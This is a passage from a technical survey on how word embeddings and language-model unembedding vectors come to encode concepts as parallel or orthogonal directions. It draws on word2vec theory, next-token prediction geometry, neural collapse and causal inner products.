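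Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, need neither uniform frequencies nor vectors that favour no direction. They base their account on paraphrase, where two sets of words paraphrase each other if similar words occur around both. For the king and queen analogy, "king" together with "woman" would have to paraphrase "queen" together with "man". To get from such sets to sums of vectors, one can use the identity

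log [p(c | king, woman)/p(c)] = PMI(king, c) + PMI(woman, c) + error.

The error is zero if "king" and "woman" occur independently of each other, both in the text as a whole and near c. Allen and Hospedales write out such errors. The parallelogram follows only if the errors are small or cancel and the paraphrase holds, and real text may not meet either condition. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects this explanation.

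### Learning the eigenvectors of M* one at a time

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, work out which short vectors training finds, after simplifying word2vec's loss. They use one vector per word instead of two and replace the logarithms in the loss with quadratic curves that match them near zero. Let Pᵢⱼ be the observed share of pairs that consist of words i and j, and PᵢPⱼ the share that chance predicts. If x is the dot product of the two words' vectors, the loss for the pair is

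Pᵢⱼ (x²/4 − x) + PᵢPⱼ (x²/4 + x),

apart from a weight that the pair may carry. It is lowest at

x = M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

This defines M*, the normalised co-occurrence matrix. (In the general definition, the observed and chance shares can have different weights.) Each entry is the excess of observed over chance co-occurrence, divided by the average of the two. With natural logarithms, M* = 2 tanh(PMI/2), so M* and PMI nearly agree for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, but M* always stays between −2 and 2. The Wikipedia counts show the difference:

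| Pair | Observed ÷ chance | PMI (natural log) | M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry, pie | 20.8 | 3.04 | 1.82 |
| information, data | 1.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| cherry, computer | 0.01 | −4.64 | −1.96 |
| strawberry, computer | 0 | −∞ | −2 |

Karkada and colleagues then weight the pairs so that an error of a given size adds the same amount to the loss for every pair. This resembles word2vec's practice of skipping many occurrences of very common words. The loss becomes the sum of squared differences between the dot products and the entries of M*, up to a constant factor and an added constant. The best vectors with d entries can now be computed exactly by taking the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues and multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue, as in the earlier example of "owl" and "hawk".

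They also solve for the course of training. Starting from very small random vectors, the strength of each eigenvector's pattern grows exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue λ, then levels off at λ. From a starting strength s, this takes about (1/λ) ln(λ/s) units of time. If s is one millionth, a pattern with eigenvalue 10 takes 1.6 units and one with eigenvalue 5 takes 3.1. The embedding therefore learns the patterns one after another, strongest first, until it has used all its dimensions. Stopping early gives much the same vectors as training a smaller model to the end. Gradient descent thus has an implicit bias towards few dimensions, but the patterns come from the co-occurrence counts.

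To check the theory, Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 entries per vector. They used a standard set of analogy questions, on which word2vec and four alternatives scored as follows:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified loss, trained by gradient descent | 65.1% |
| Top eigenvectors of M*, computed directly | 66.3% |
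| PMI with negative values set to zero, factorised directly | 50.6% |
| PMI, factorised directly | 8.4% |

Vectors computed directly from M*, without training, did almost as well as word2vec. PMI did badly because least squares mostly fits the very negative entries of pairs that rarely or never co-occur. Levy and Goldberg had also found that direct factorisation did worse than word2vec on analogies, and suspected that word2vec benefited from giving frequent pairs more weight. The result for M* suggests that this weighting matters less than keeping the entries bounded, since M* came close to word2vec while weighting all pairs equally.

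The strongest patterns are broad topics. The first three correspond to personal names, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. More abstract differences, such as "went" − "going", combine a few strong patterns with many weak ones. Several of the strong patterns in this example concern history or change over time. Within a family of about 30 such pairs, the differences look like one shared vector plus random noise. As the word vectors gain dimensions, they first capture more of the shared vector and then mostly noise.

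This noise makes the analogy score a poor measure of how parallel the differences are. As Karkada and colleagues increased the number of dimensions, the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors for the fourth word fell sharply, but the score often stayed high because the other words also moved further from the prediction. Excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers also raises the score.

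The theory relies on approximations that Karkada and colleagues tested separately. The quadratic curves hardly changed how the patterns grew, while the equal weighting made the steps between them cleaner than in ordinary word2vec. Their derivation for random starting vectors drops some small terms without a full proof that they stay small. The theory also simplifies word2vec by using one vector per word. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that word2vec's word vectors occupy a narrow cone pointing away from the neighbour vectors, so the two sets are not interchangeable. Even so, the strongest patterns in ordinary word2vec closely matched those of the simplified model.

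### A parallelogram from four words

The theory explains how word2vec finds the top eigenvectors of M*, but not why these eigenvectors should produce parallelograms. A table of four words shows how they can. Let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let g be +1 for female words and −1 for male ones. Suppose that the entry for two words with attributes (r, g) and (r′, g′) is

a + b·r·r′ + c·g·g′,

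where a, b and c are positive. Two words have a larger entry if they agree in royalty or in gender. The vectors (√a, √b·r, √c·g) reproduce the table exactly, since their dot products equal its entries.

| Word | r | g | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | −1 | (√a, √b, −√c) |
| queen | +1 | +1 | (√a, √b, √c) |
| man | −1 | −1 | (√a, −√b, −√c) |
| woman | −1 | +1 | (√a, −√b, √c) |

King − man + woman is (√a, √b, √c), which is exactly the vector for "queen". The three coordinates come from the table's eigenvectors, which are a constant, a royalty pattern and a gender pattern, with eigenvalues 4a, 4b and 4c. If gender is the weakest pattern and we keep only the other two dimensions, "king" and "queen" have the same vector, and so do "man" and "woman".

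Suppose that gender affects co-occurrence differently for royal words than for others. This adds an interaction term, e·(rg)·(r′g′), with e positive. Each vector gains a fourth coordinate, √e·rg, which is −√e for "king" and "woman" and +√e for "queen" and "man". In this coordinate, king − man + woman is −3√e and "queen" is +√e, so the two differ by 4√e. The cosine between the king-to-queen and man-to-woman differences falls from 1 to (c − e)/(c + e).

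An interaction term can also appear when the attributes act independently, if we use the wrong table. Suppose that agreeing in royalty multiplies the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence by 1.5 and disagreeing multiplies it by 0.5, while the factors for gender are 1.3 and 0.7. The ratio is then

(1 + 0.5·r·r′)(1 + 0.3·g·g′) = 1 + 0.5·r·r′ + 0.3·g·g′ + 0.15·(rg)·(r′g′).

The last term comes from multiplying the two factors, although neither attribute changes the effect of the other. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and removes it. M* removes most of it:

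| Quantity in the table | b | c | e | Cosine between the gender differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of observed to chance | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| M* | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.014 | 0.90 |
| PMI | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |

(For M* and PMI the constant a is negative in this example, but every word has the same constant, so it cancels in all the differences.)

Dropping the weakest eigenvector, which is the interaction, repairs the ratio table for these four words but doesn't work in general. If two other attributes have strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, their interaction has a strength of 0.72, well above the 0.3 for gender. Any cut-off that keeps gender then also keeps that interaction.

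### Testing the attribute model

Korchinski and colleagues extend this idea to any number of attributes. They represent each word as a list of d attributes with values of +1 or −1, an approach taken from psychological experiments in which people describe words by listing features. The co-occurrence ratio of two words is a product with one factor per attribute. Its logarithm, the PMI, is therefore a sum with one term per attribute. As a result, the PMI matrix has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, however large the vocabulary, and vectors with few dimensions can fully reproduce its geometry. The ratio condition for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" now holds exactly, because changing a word's gender changes only one factor.

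The simulations used eight binary attributes, which give 256 possible words. Vectors from the PMI matrix with at least eight entries gave the correct answer to every analogy, whether the attributes were similar in strength or very different. Vectors from the ratios did worse when the strengths varied widely, because interactions between strong attributes displaced weak ones.

Korchinski and colleagues found the same contrast in Wikipedia text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 19,544 analogy questions in 13 families, such as plurals and nationalities. Vectors from the logarithms did better than vectors from the ratios, and their score levelled off as the number of dimensions grew. Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to every ratio before taking its logarithm to avoid infinite values, so no entry was below −4.6. This lower limit is probably one reason their logarithms worked well while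 the PMI matrix in Karkada and colleagues' comparison scored only 8.4%.

Real text is noisier than the model, and a real vocabulary has no word for most combinations of attributes. Neither changes the leading eigenvectors much, because an attribute affects every entry of the table in a coordinated way. In a table of N words, a shared attribute produces an eigenvalue of order N, while independent errors in the entries produce eigenvalues of order √N. In a simulation with 12 attributes and 4,096 possible words, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words, which discarded nearly 98% of the table, and added noise to the remaining entries. The analogies still held very well for vectors with at least 12 dimensions. Much longer vectors do worse on noisy tables, because the additional dimensions contain mostly noise.

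The same reasoning explains why analogies survive when the training data contain no direct co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen" or "man" with "woman", as Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found in 2020. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on their Wikipedia table by setting the PMI of all such pairs in a family to zero, and accuracy fell only slightly. In the model with eight attributes, the deletion changes 256 of 65,536 entries, or 0.4%. Accuracy still reached 100% with eight-entry vectors, whether the deleted pairs differed in the strongest attribute or the weakest. Most of the information about the gender of "king" and "queen" is in how often each occurs near hundreds of other words, such as "he", "she", "beard" and "dress", and the deletion doesn't change those counts.

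### What analogies require of the text

The score for M* shows that analogies require neither a deep network nor next-token prediction. Counting word pairs within a window and computing eigenvectors is enough to answer about two-thirds of the questions, without using word order. Next-token prediction can also produce analogies, since Mikolov and colleagues' recurrent network was trained to predict the next word. The weak results for latent semantic analysis in 2013 were not due to a general limit of counting, since a different table of counts later came within two percentage points of word2vec.

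Analogies require attributes that act nearly independently in the text. One could test this by replacing "she" with "he" only near royal words. "She" would then no longer distinguish "queen" from "king" but would still distinguish "woman" from "man", so the two differences should become less parallel. Deleting the direct pairs does not test this requirement, because it leaves the effect of gender on all the other words unchanged.

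Independence is only approximate in real text. "Queen" also occurs near "bee" and "chess", for reasons unrelated to gender or royalty, and Korchinski and colleagues note that words with several meanings, such as "bank", do not fit their model well. Hierarchical attributes, such as those in a taxonomy, also fit poorly. Whether an animal is a bird of prey depends on whether it is a bird, so the two attributes cannot vary independently. Korchinski and colleagues partly allow for this by adding a neutral value of 0 for attributes that do not apply to a word, but the attributes in their model still act independently of one another. When the neutral value has only a weak effect on co-occurrence, the contrasts between +1 and −1 keep almost the same eigenvalues.

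## How next-token training turns data regularities into parallel directions

Word2vec learns from pairs of nearby words, while a language model learns to predict the next token from all the text before it. Its training statistics therefore form a different table, in which each column is a distinct context, each row is a token, and each entry is the share of that context's occurrences in which the token came next. Most entries are zero because few different tokens ever follow any particular context longer than a few words.

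Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the logits of tokens that never occur and the higher logits of the others. This affects the directions of the vectors.

### Which tokens can follow which contexts

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, work out these directions for a simplified model. They treat each context vector as a free parameter instead of computing it from the text with a network. They also assume the vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. They add a small penalty on the squared lengths of all the vectors and study the best solution as the penalty shrinks to zero, instead of analyzing gradient descent.

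They prove that the table of logits then splits into two parts. One part stays finite and reproduces the frequencies of the tokens that do occur. If "beaches" follows a context twice as often as "restaurants", their logits in that context differ by log 2. The other part grows without limit and separates the tokens that follow a context from those that never do. Because only this second part grows, it eventually determines the directions of the vectors, and it depends only on which tokens ever follow each context.

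The direction of the growing part is a table L. Within each context, all tokens that occur have equal entries in L, and these exceed the entries of all other tokens by at least 1. Among the tables that satisfy these constraints, L has the smallest sum of singular values, which favours tables built from few patterns. A simpler table often comes close to L and sometimes equals it. This table starts with 1 where a token ever follows a context and 0 where it does not, and each column's average is then subtracted.

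Suppose, for example, that a text contains only four contexts and four next tokens:

| | They crowned the new | The stranger was a | He was a good | She was a good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| queen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| man | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the column averages turns every entry into ½ or −½. A singular value decomposition splits the result into patterns, each with a strength, a number for each token and a number for each context. This matrix has two patterns, royalty and gender, both with strength √2. Multiplying each pattern's token numbers by the square root of its strength gives the unembedding vectors, up to overall length and a rotation. The vectors are (0.59, −0.59) for "king", (0.59, 0.59) for "queen", (−0.59, −0.59) for "man" and (−0.59, 0.59) for "woman". Queen − king and woman − man both equal (0, 1.19), so the four vectors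 form an exact parallelogram.

Real text also contains contexts that only one of these words can follow. We can add "The lion is called the" for "king", "The bees protect their" for "queen", and one such context each for "man" and "woman". These contexts add a third pattern, the interaction that separates "king" and "woman" from "queen" and "man".

| Contexts in the text | Strength of royalty | Strength of gender | Strength of interaction | Cosine between the gender differences |
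|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four shared contexts | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared contexts and four with one continuation | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Only the four with one continuation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In all three cases, the centred table is the exact solution. The log-ratio condition explains why the cosine falls. After "The lion is called the", the log-odds of "queen" over "king" drop without limit while the log-odds of "woman" over "man" do not change, so the two log-odds cannot be proportional in every context. In this theory, parallel differences therefore come from contexts sharing next tokens in a regular way.

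Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on five-word contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Their dataset had a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained a four-layer transformer with 128-dimensional vectors until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. After training, the cosines between its vectors resembled those computed from the data alone. For example, the contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had closely aligned vectors, because similar words can follow both. A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 complete stories, with about 100,000 distinct contexts, also developed a geometry close to that of the centred table.

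Large language models violate two of the assumptions. The smallest GPT-2 has about 65 times as many tokens in its vocabulary as entries in each vector, and large models stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum. In the theorem's limit, a token that followed a context once counts as much as one that followed it a thousand times, but frequencies probably still affect the directions in a model that stops earlier. Zhao and colleagues also use the shrinking penalty as a stand-in for gradient descent, but nobody has proved that the two lead to the same solution here.

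### Singular vectors as concepts

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) call each pattern in the centred table a concept. In one of their datasets, every sentence has the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern gives plants such as "tulip" negative numbers and animals such as "dog" positive ones. The second separates mammals from other animals. These categories follow from the attributes that the organisms share, since the data contains no category labels.

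Zhao and Thrampoulidis also studied more natural text, using 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from TinyStories or from Wikipedia articles. Single patterns were mostly not interpretable there, but grouping words that had the same combination of signs on the five to seven strongest patterns gave recognisable categories, including past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. This structure is weaker than a concept direction because the words in a group lie in the same region of the space, but the difference between "walk" and "walked" need not be parallel to the difference between "jump" and "jumped".

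They also found readable groups in GPT-2 by decomposing its unembedding matrix, because the full table of contexts was too large to compute. This shows that sign combinations pick out categories in a real model, but they did not test whether those categories come from the table.

Stronger patterns also appear earlier in training, as they do in Karkada and colleagues' simplified word2vec. A two-layer transformer trained on the organism sentences had learned to tell animals from plants after 20 passes through the data. It learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, between passes 40 and 200. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove that the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength for a squared-error loss, but not for the loss that language models use.

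### Parallel differences from hidden concepts

The centred table describes the data without assuming any underlying concepts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that concepts generate the text. In its model, a token is a complete list of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is royal and whether it is female, and every possible list has its own token. A context determines some of the answers and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so either "king" or "queen" can follow.

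Their Theorem 3 concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that in all of them the log-odds of the female token over its male counterpart equal the same number a, whichever pair we choose. This is the case if the concepts are independent. Then

λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a = λ(x)·(γ(woman) − γ(man))

for every such context x. The two differences must therefore agree, except in directions that are perpendicular to all these context vectors. If gender depends directly on k other concepts, the result is weaker. Jiang and colleagues show that the gender differences then lie in a space of at most 2ᵏ dimensions, again ignoring directions that the relevant contexts do not reach. With two such concepts, that allows four dimensions instead of one.

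In their simulations, however, the differences came out nearly parallel even when the concepts depended on one another at random. Theorem 3 cannot explain this, so Jiang and colleagues turned to the contexts that settle the concept. Let w₁ be the vector of a context that settles gender as female, w₀ the vector of one that settles it as male, and δ the difference γ(queen) − γ(king). After the first context, "king" has a true probability of zero. If we compare only these two tokens, the loss there is log(1 + exp(−δ·w₁)), which is close to exp(−δ·w₁) once it is small. The same reasoning for the second context gives a total of

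exp(−δ·w₁) + exp(δ·w₀).

This is the loss of a classifier that separates w₁ from w₀. Many vectors δ separate them, and lengthening any of these vectors reduces the loss further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent turns such a classifier towards the maximum-margin solution, an example of implicit bias. Here, that solution is the shortest δ with δ·w₁ ≥ 1 and δ·w₀ ≤ −1.

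The conditions on δ depend only on the two context vectors. The difference γ(woman) − γ(man) must satisfy the same conditions, so it turns in the same direction, which is Theorem 4. For example, if w₁ = (2, 1) and w₀ = (−2, 1), the shortest solution is (½, 0). Even if queen − king starts as (0, 3) and woman − man as (1, −2), which point in nearly opposite directions, both turn towards (1, 0). They turn slowly because each step shrinks as the loss falls, and the length of δ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

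Theorem 5 lets the context vectors change as well. The main idea is already visible with one vector u on the token side, one vector v on the context side and the loss ℓ = exp(−u·v). A step of size η replaces u with u + ηℓv and v with v + ηℓu. Adding and subtracting the two updates shows that

u + v is multiplied by 1 + ηℓ, while u − v is multiplied by 1 − ηℓ.

The sum of u and v keeps its direction and grows without limit, while their difference shrinks, so both vectors end up pointing along their original sum. In the full theorem, queen − king and woman − man become parallel to each other and to w₁ − w₀. The proof assumes that all the vectors start out perpendicular to each other and equally long, which is nearly true of random vectors with many entries.

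For the simulations, Jiang and colleagues drew random graphs to decide which concepts influence which, and random probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. A model with m concepts had 2ᵐ tokens and vectors with only m entries. The average cosines after training were:

| Concepts | Between token differences | Between context differences | Token differences with context differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
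| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The alignment is weaker when the data are more like language. In one test with 12 concepts, some combinations of answers had no token and the training data covered only some of the possible contexts. Token differences still had an average cosine of 0.896, but the average for context differences fell to 0.551.

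The alignment is weaker still in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words and compared the difference between their context vectors with the difference between the unembedding vectors of the changed words. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones. Matching pairs scored higher, as predicted, but 0.042 is far below the 0.98 in the simulations and not much above the typical magnitude of about 0.016 for two random vectors with as many dimensions as LLaMA-2's. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low values to the complexity of language and add that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension.

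The theory also simplifies the problem in ways that favour parallel directions. The loss in Theorems 4 and 5 covers one concept and two contexts, and it leaves out competition from other tokens. In a full model, "king" belongs to several pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "king" and "kings", and each pair influences its vector. The one-to-one match between tokens and lists of answers excludes synonyms and words with several senses, such as "bass". The model also assumes that a context that determines gender does so for every pair, so "king" and "man" become impossible in the same contexts. That regularity is in the data, and gradient descent adds a tendency to make the differences parallel even when the remaining log-odds do not match.

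### Why ordinary angles carry meaning

Jiang and colleagues found that in LLaMA-2, differences between unembedding vectors were somewhat aligned under the ordinary dot product when they represented the same concept, and nearly perpendicular when they represented different concepts. They found this even though the probabilities do not fix the angles between unembedding vectors.

Training can determine properties of the vectors that the probabilities do not. In one dimension, a token entry of 4 and a context entry of 1 give the same logit as two entries of 2, but a penalty on squared length is smaller for the two 2s (2² + 2² = 8) than for the 4 and 1 (4² + 1² = 17). Zhao and colleagues (2024) show that in many dimensions, under the same kind of penalty, the logits determine the Gram matrix of the unembedding vectors, and therefore all the angles between them. The penalty also makes the unembedding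 vectors average to zero, which fixes the origin. Weight decay, which is common in language-model training, acts in a similar way.

Gradient descent can have this effect without a penalty. When a model computes UVᵀ from two matrices U and V, training with very small steps keeps UᵀU − VᵀV constant, a property that Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, calls balancedness. If both matrices start close to zero, this difference stays close to zero, and the strength of each pattern splits equally between the token and context vectors, as it does with the penalty.

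In Jiang and colleagues' model, the matching of token and context vectors makes the directions of unrelated concepts perpendicular. Suppose that gender and royalty are unrelated. Learning that the next word is royal changes the context vector but not the log-odds of "queen" over "king", so the change must be perpendicular to γ(queen) − γ(king). If the change also points along the royalty direction of the unembedding vectors, as matching implies, the royalty and gender directions are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. But a right angle is not evidence that two concepts are independent, because the directions of dependent concepts were also nearly perpendicular in the simulations.

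The argument is less secure for Adam, which usually trains language models and adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Rotating all the vectors leaves the loss unchanged and does not affect plain gradient descent, but it changes what Adam does. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function in rotated coordinates. They stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. Their attention weights ended up 56% apart under Adam, though Singh did not test unembedding vectors.

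Adam also has a different implicit bias. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that a version of Adam maximises the margin relative to a vector's largest entry instead of its ordinary length. If the only condition is δ·(2, 1) ≥ 1, the shortest δ is (0.4, 0.2), but the δ whose largest entry is smallest is (⅓, ⅓). The concept direction therefore depends on the optimiser, although different pairs can still end up parallel because the same conditions apply to them. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their simulations with Adam, the average cosine between token differences was 0.91 in simulations with three concepts and at least 0.966 in those with four or more.

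If training did not favour particular angles between token embeddings, those angles should often differ between separately trained models. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared models of different sizes within three families. They computed the cosine between every pair of 20,000 token embeddings in each model and measured how well these cosines correlated across models. The correlations were mostly high in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, even though the models' embeddings had different numbers of dimensions.

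The larger Llama 3 models store separate vectors for input and output. Their output (unembedding) vectors had a shared geometry but their input vectors did not, which suggests that similar training data alone do not produce matching angles everywhere in a model. However, models in the same family probably also share much of their training procedure, so the comparison does not show whether the data or the optimiser produced the angles that do match. The Gemma 2 models are an exception, because their correlations were low and Lee and colleagues could not explain why.

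### Semantic geometry without shared next tokens

Most long contexts occur only once in a training text, so each has a single recorded next token. In this case, the theory with free context vectors predicts that "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" end up at equal angles to one another, and that the gender differences are perpendicular instead of parallel (third row of the earlier table).

This arrangement is known as neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 in image classifiers trained on equally common labels. After long training, all images with the same label had nearly the same vector, and the vectors for different labels were equally far apart, so cars were as far from trucks as from dogs. Language models train mostly on contexts that have only one continuation in the data, yet their vectors reflect similarities in meaning.

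In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this puzzle with artificial languages in which every context has exactly one possible next token. In the simplest language, each input consists of an identification number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape. For example, the correct output for "768 Dark_Red Small_Circle" is "Red_Circle". There are 800 inputs and eight outputs. Since "Red_Circle" and "Red_Square" are different tokens, nothing in the outputs indicates that they have something in common.

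Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with one to eight layers on this language for 10,000 passes through the data. At intervals during training, they computed the Gram matrix of the context vectors and correlated it with two reference tables. The first table gives the number of attributes that two inputs share, so a red circle scores 2 with another red circle, 1 with a red square and 0 with a blue square. The second records only whether their outputs are the same, which is the pattern neural collapse predicts.

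The correlation with shared attributes rose early and came close to 1 in some models. It then fell, while the correlation with the output-only table kept rising. The largest models showed both phases most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain the early structure. The same rise and fall appeared when Zhao and colleagues compared only inputs with different outputs, so the early correlation did not come only from identical outputs clustering together.

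They found a similar course in two more complex languages. In one, the classes of a sentence's subject and verb together determine its object, and some classes are much more common than others. In the other, brackets mark a tree structure, and a word's position in the tree determines whether the word controls the output. The semantic structure faded less in the tree language, especially in models with vectors of only 8 or 16 entries.

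The effect arises because a network uses the same weights for "red" wherever the word appears. The theory with free context vectors leaves this out, since it gives every context its own vector and ignores the words in it. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model without attention that adds one vector per input feature and scales the sum to length one. They prove that, from a suitable starting point, the first training step moves each context vector towards the vectors of all outputs that share an attribute with it. With 100 inputs per output, the pull on the vector for a red circle has weight 201 towards "Red_Circle", 100 towards "Blue_Circle" and each of the other three red shapes, and 0 towards the remaining three outputs.

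If training reaches the best possible solution, this model ends in neural collapse. If the vectors are not scaled to length one, the semantic structure remains at the end of training. Whether this structure fades therefore depends on how the network normalises its vectors as well as on the data.

These experiments made 10,000 passes over the training data, but large language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times. Their training may therefore end while the semantic structure is still strong, though Zhao and colleagues did not test training on fresh text. In real text, short contexts also recur with different next tokens. These contexts could produce semantic geometry through shared continuations at the same time, but the researchers deliberately excluded them.

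## Why a hierarchy of concepts should appear as orthogonal vectors

Training can make the vectors of related words line up, but this alone does not explain why a taxonomy should produce right angles. Park and colleagues derive the right angles from what the vectors should do, not from how training produces them. They require that adding an "animal" vector to a context vector make the next word more likely to be an animal without changing anything else. They derive the right angles first for contrasts such as male and female (2023) and then for taxonomies (2024).

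### Concepts that vary independently

In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues define a concept as something that the context influences, that affects the next word, and that can change on its own. Pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender, specify it. Two concepts are causally separable if an output exists for every combination of their values. Gender and English versus French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian are not, because no word is both French and Russian.

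Each concept has one direction among the unembedding vectors and another among the context vectors. For gender, the unembedding direction is given by differences such as γ(queen) − γ(king), and the context direction by changes such as the one from "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England,". Adding the context direction to a context vector must raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the log-odds of "roi" over "king", so it has a positive dot product with the unembedding direction for gender and a zero dot product with the one for language.

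For example, let the unembedding vectors be (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The token directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language, which are 45 degrees apart. Adding (1, 0) to a context vector raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1, so it also makes French more likely. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 but leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged, so (1, −1) is the context direction for gender. By the same reasoning, the context direction for language is (0, 1).

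The dot product of (1, −1) and (1, 1) is zero in every equivalent model, but the angle between the two token directions, which is 45 degrees here, could be almost any other angle.

### The causal inner product

To make angles between token directions meaningful, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with ⟨u, v⟩ = u·Mv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. This is a causal inner product if it makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. In the example, the matrix M with rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8) makes the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) orthogonal, because M(1, 1) = (0, 4) and (1, 0)·(0, 4) = 0.

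The same matrix turns token directions into context directions. M(1, 0) is (4, −4), which is parallel to (1, −1). Theorem 3.2 extends this to d dimensions, provided that each concept is separable from d − 1 others and that their token directions together span the space. If γ is a concept's token direction, then Mγ has a dot product of zero with the other d − 1 token directions and a positive dot product with γ. The concept's context direction is the only direction that meets these conditions. After a change of coordinates by the square root of M, each concept's token and context directions coincide. A researcher can then find a direction from word pairs and use it to steer contexts.

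Finding M directly would require knowing the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that a token's values on two separable concepts are uncorrelated when tokens are drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For instance, learning that a random word is French should reveal little about its gender. This assumption still leaves d numbers free, which set the relative scales of the concepts. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they take the simplest option, M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which amounts to whitening those vectors.

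In the four-word example, whitening gives exactly the matrix M above. If "reine" were missing, gender and language would be correlated among the remaining three words, and the angle after whitening would be 60 degrees instead of 90. Real vocabularies have such gaps. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own.

### Tests with word pairs

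Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. They compared each pair's vector difference with the average difference for the concept's other pairs. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned substantially better than random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats".

Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal after whitening, while related ones, such as different verb endings, were not. The ordinary dot product gave similar results in LLaMA-2 but not in Gemma-2B, where whitening still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that the reason may be weight tying, since Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output.

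The directions also worked for probing and steering. The French-to-Spanish direction distinguished context vectors from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male-to-female direction did not. The steering test used 15 unfinished sentences for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" as the most likely next word. Adding the male-to-female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and hardly changed those of "King" over "king". For the prompt "Long live the", "queen" moved into first place and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

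Word pairs can define only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no matching pairs of tokens, and that one pair can fit several concepts. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite. "Animal" has no natural opposite either, so a theory of taxonomies needs a definition of concepts that doesn't rely on word pairs.

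### A vector for "animal"

The 2023 definition requires only that steering towards a concept not change causally separable concepts. "Animal" is not causally separable from the contrast between mammal and bird, because every mammal is an animal. A direction for "animal" could therefore meet this definition even if it also raised the odds of mammal over bird, and it would then represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". In the 2024 paper, Park and colleagues add the requirement that steering towards a concept not change any concept subordinate to it, so adding the animal vector must leave the odds of mammal versus bird unchanged.

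Theorem 4 follows from this requirement. Park and colleagues illustrate it with the context "I have a" and the words "dog", "tiger", "car" and "flower". Let u be the animal direction, scaled to length one, and let g(y) be the unembedding vector of token y in the new coordinates. Adding u changes the log-odds of "dog" over "tiger" by

u·(g(dog) − g(tiger)),

which must be zero. All animal words therefore have the same dot product with u. All other words also share one value, which is lower because adding u has to favour animals. We can move the origin so that the lower value is 0, and call the higher value b.

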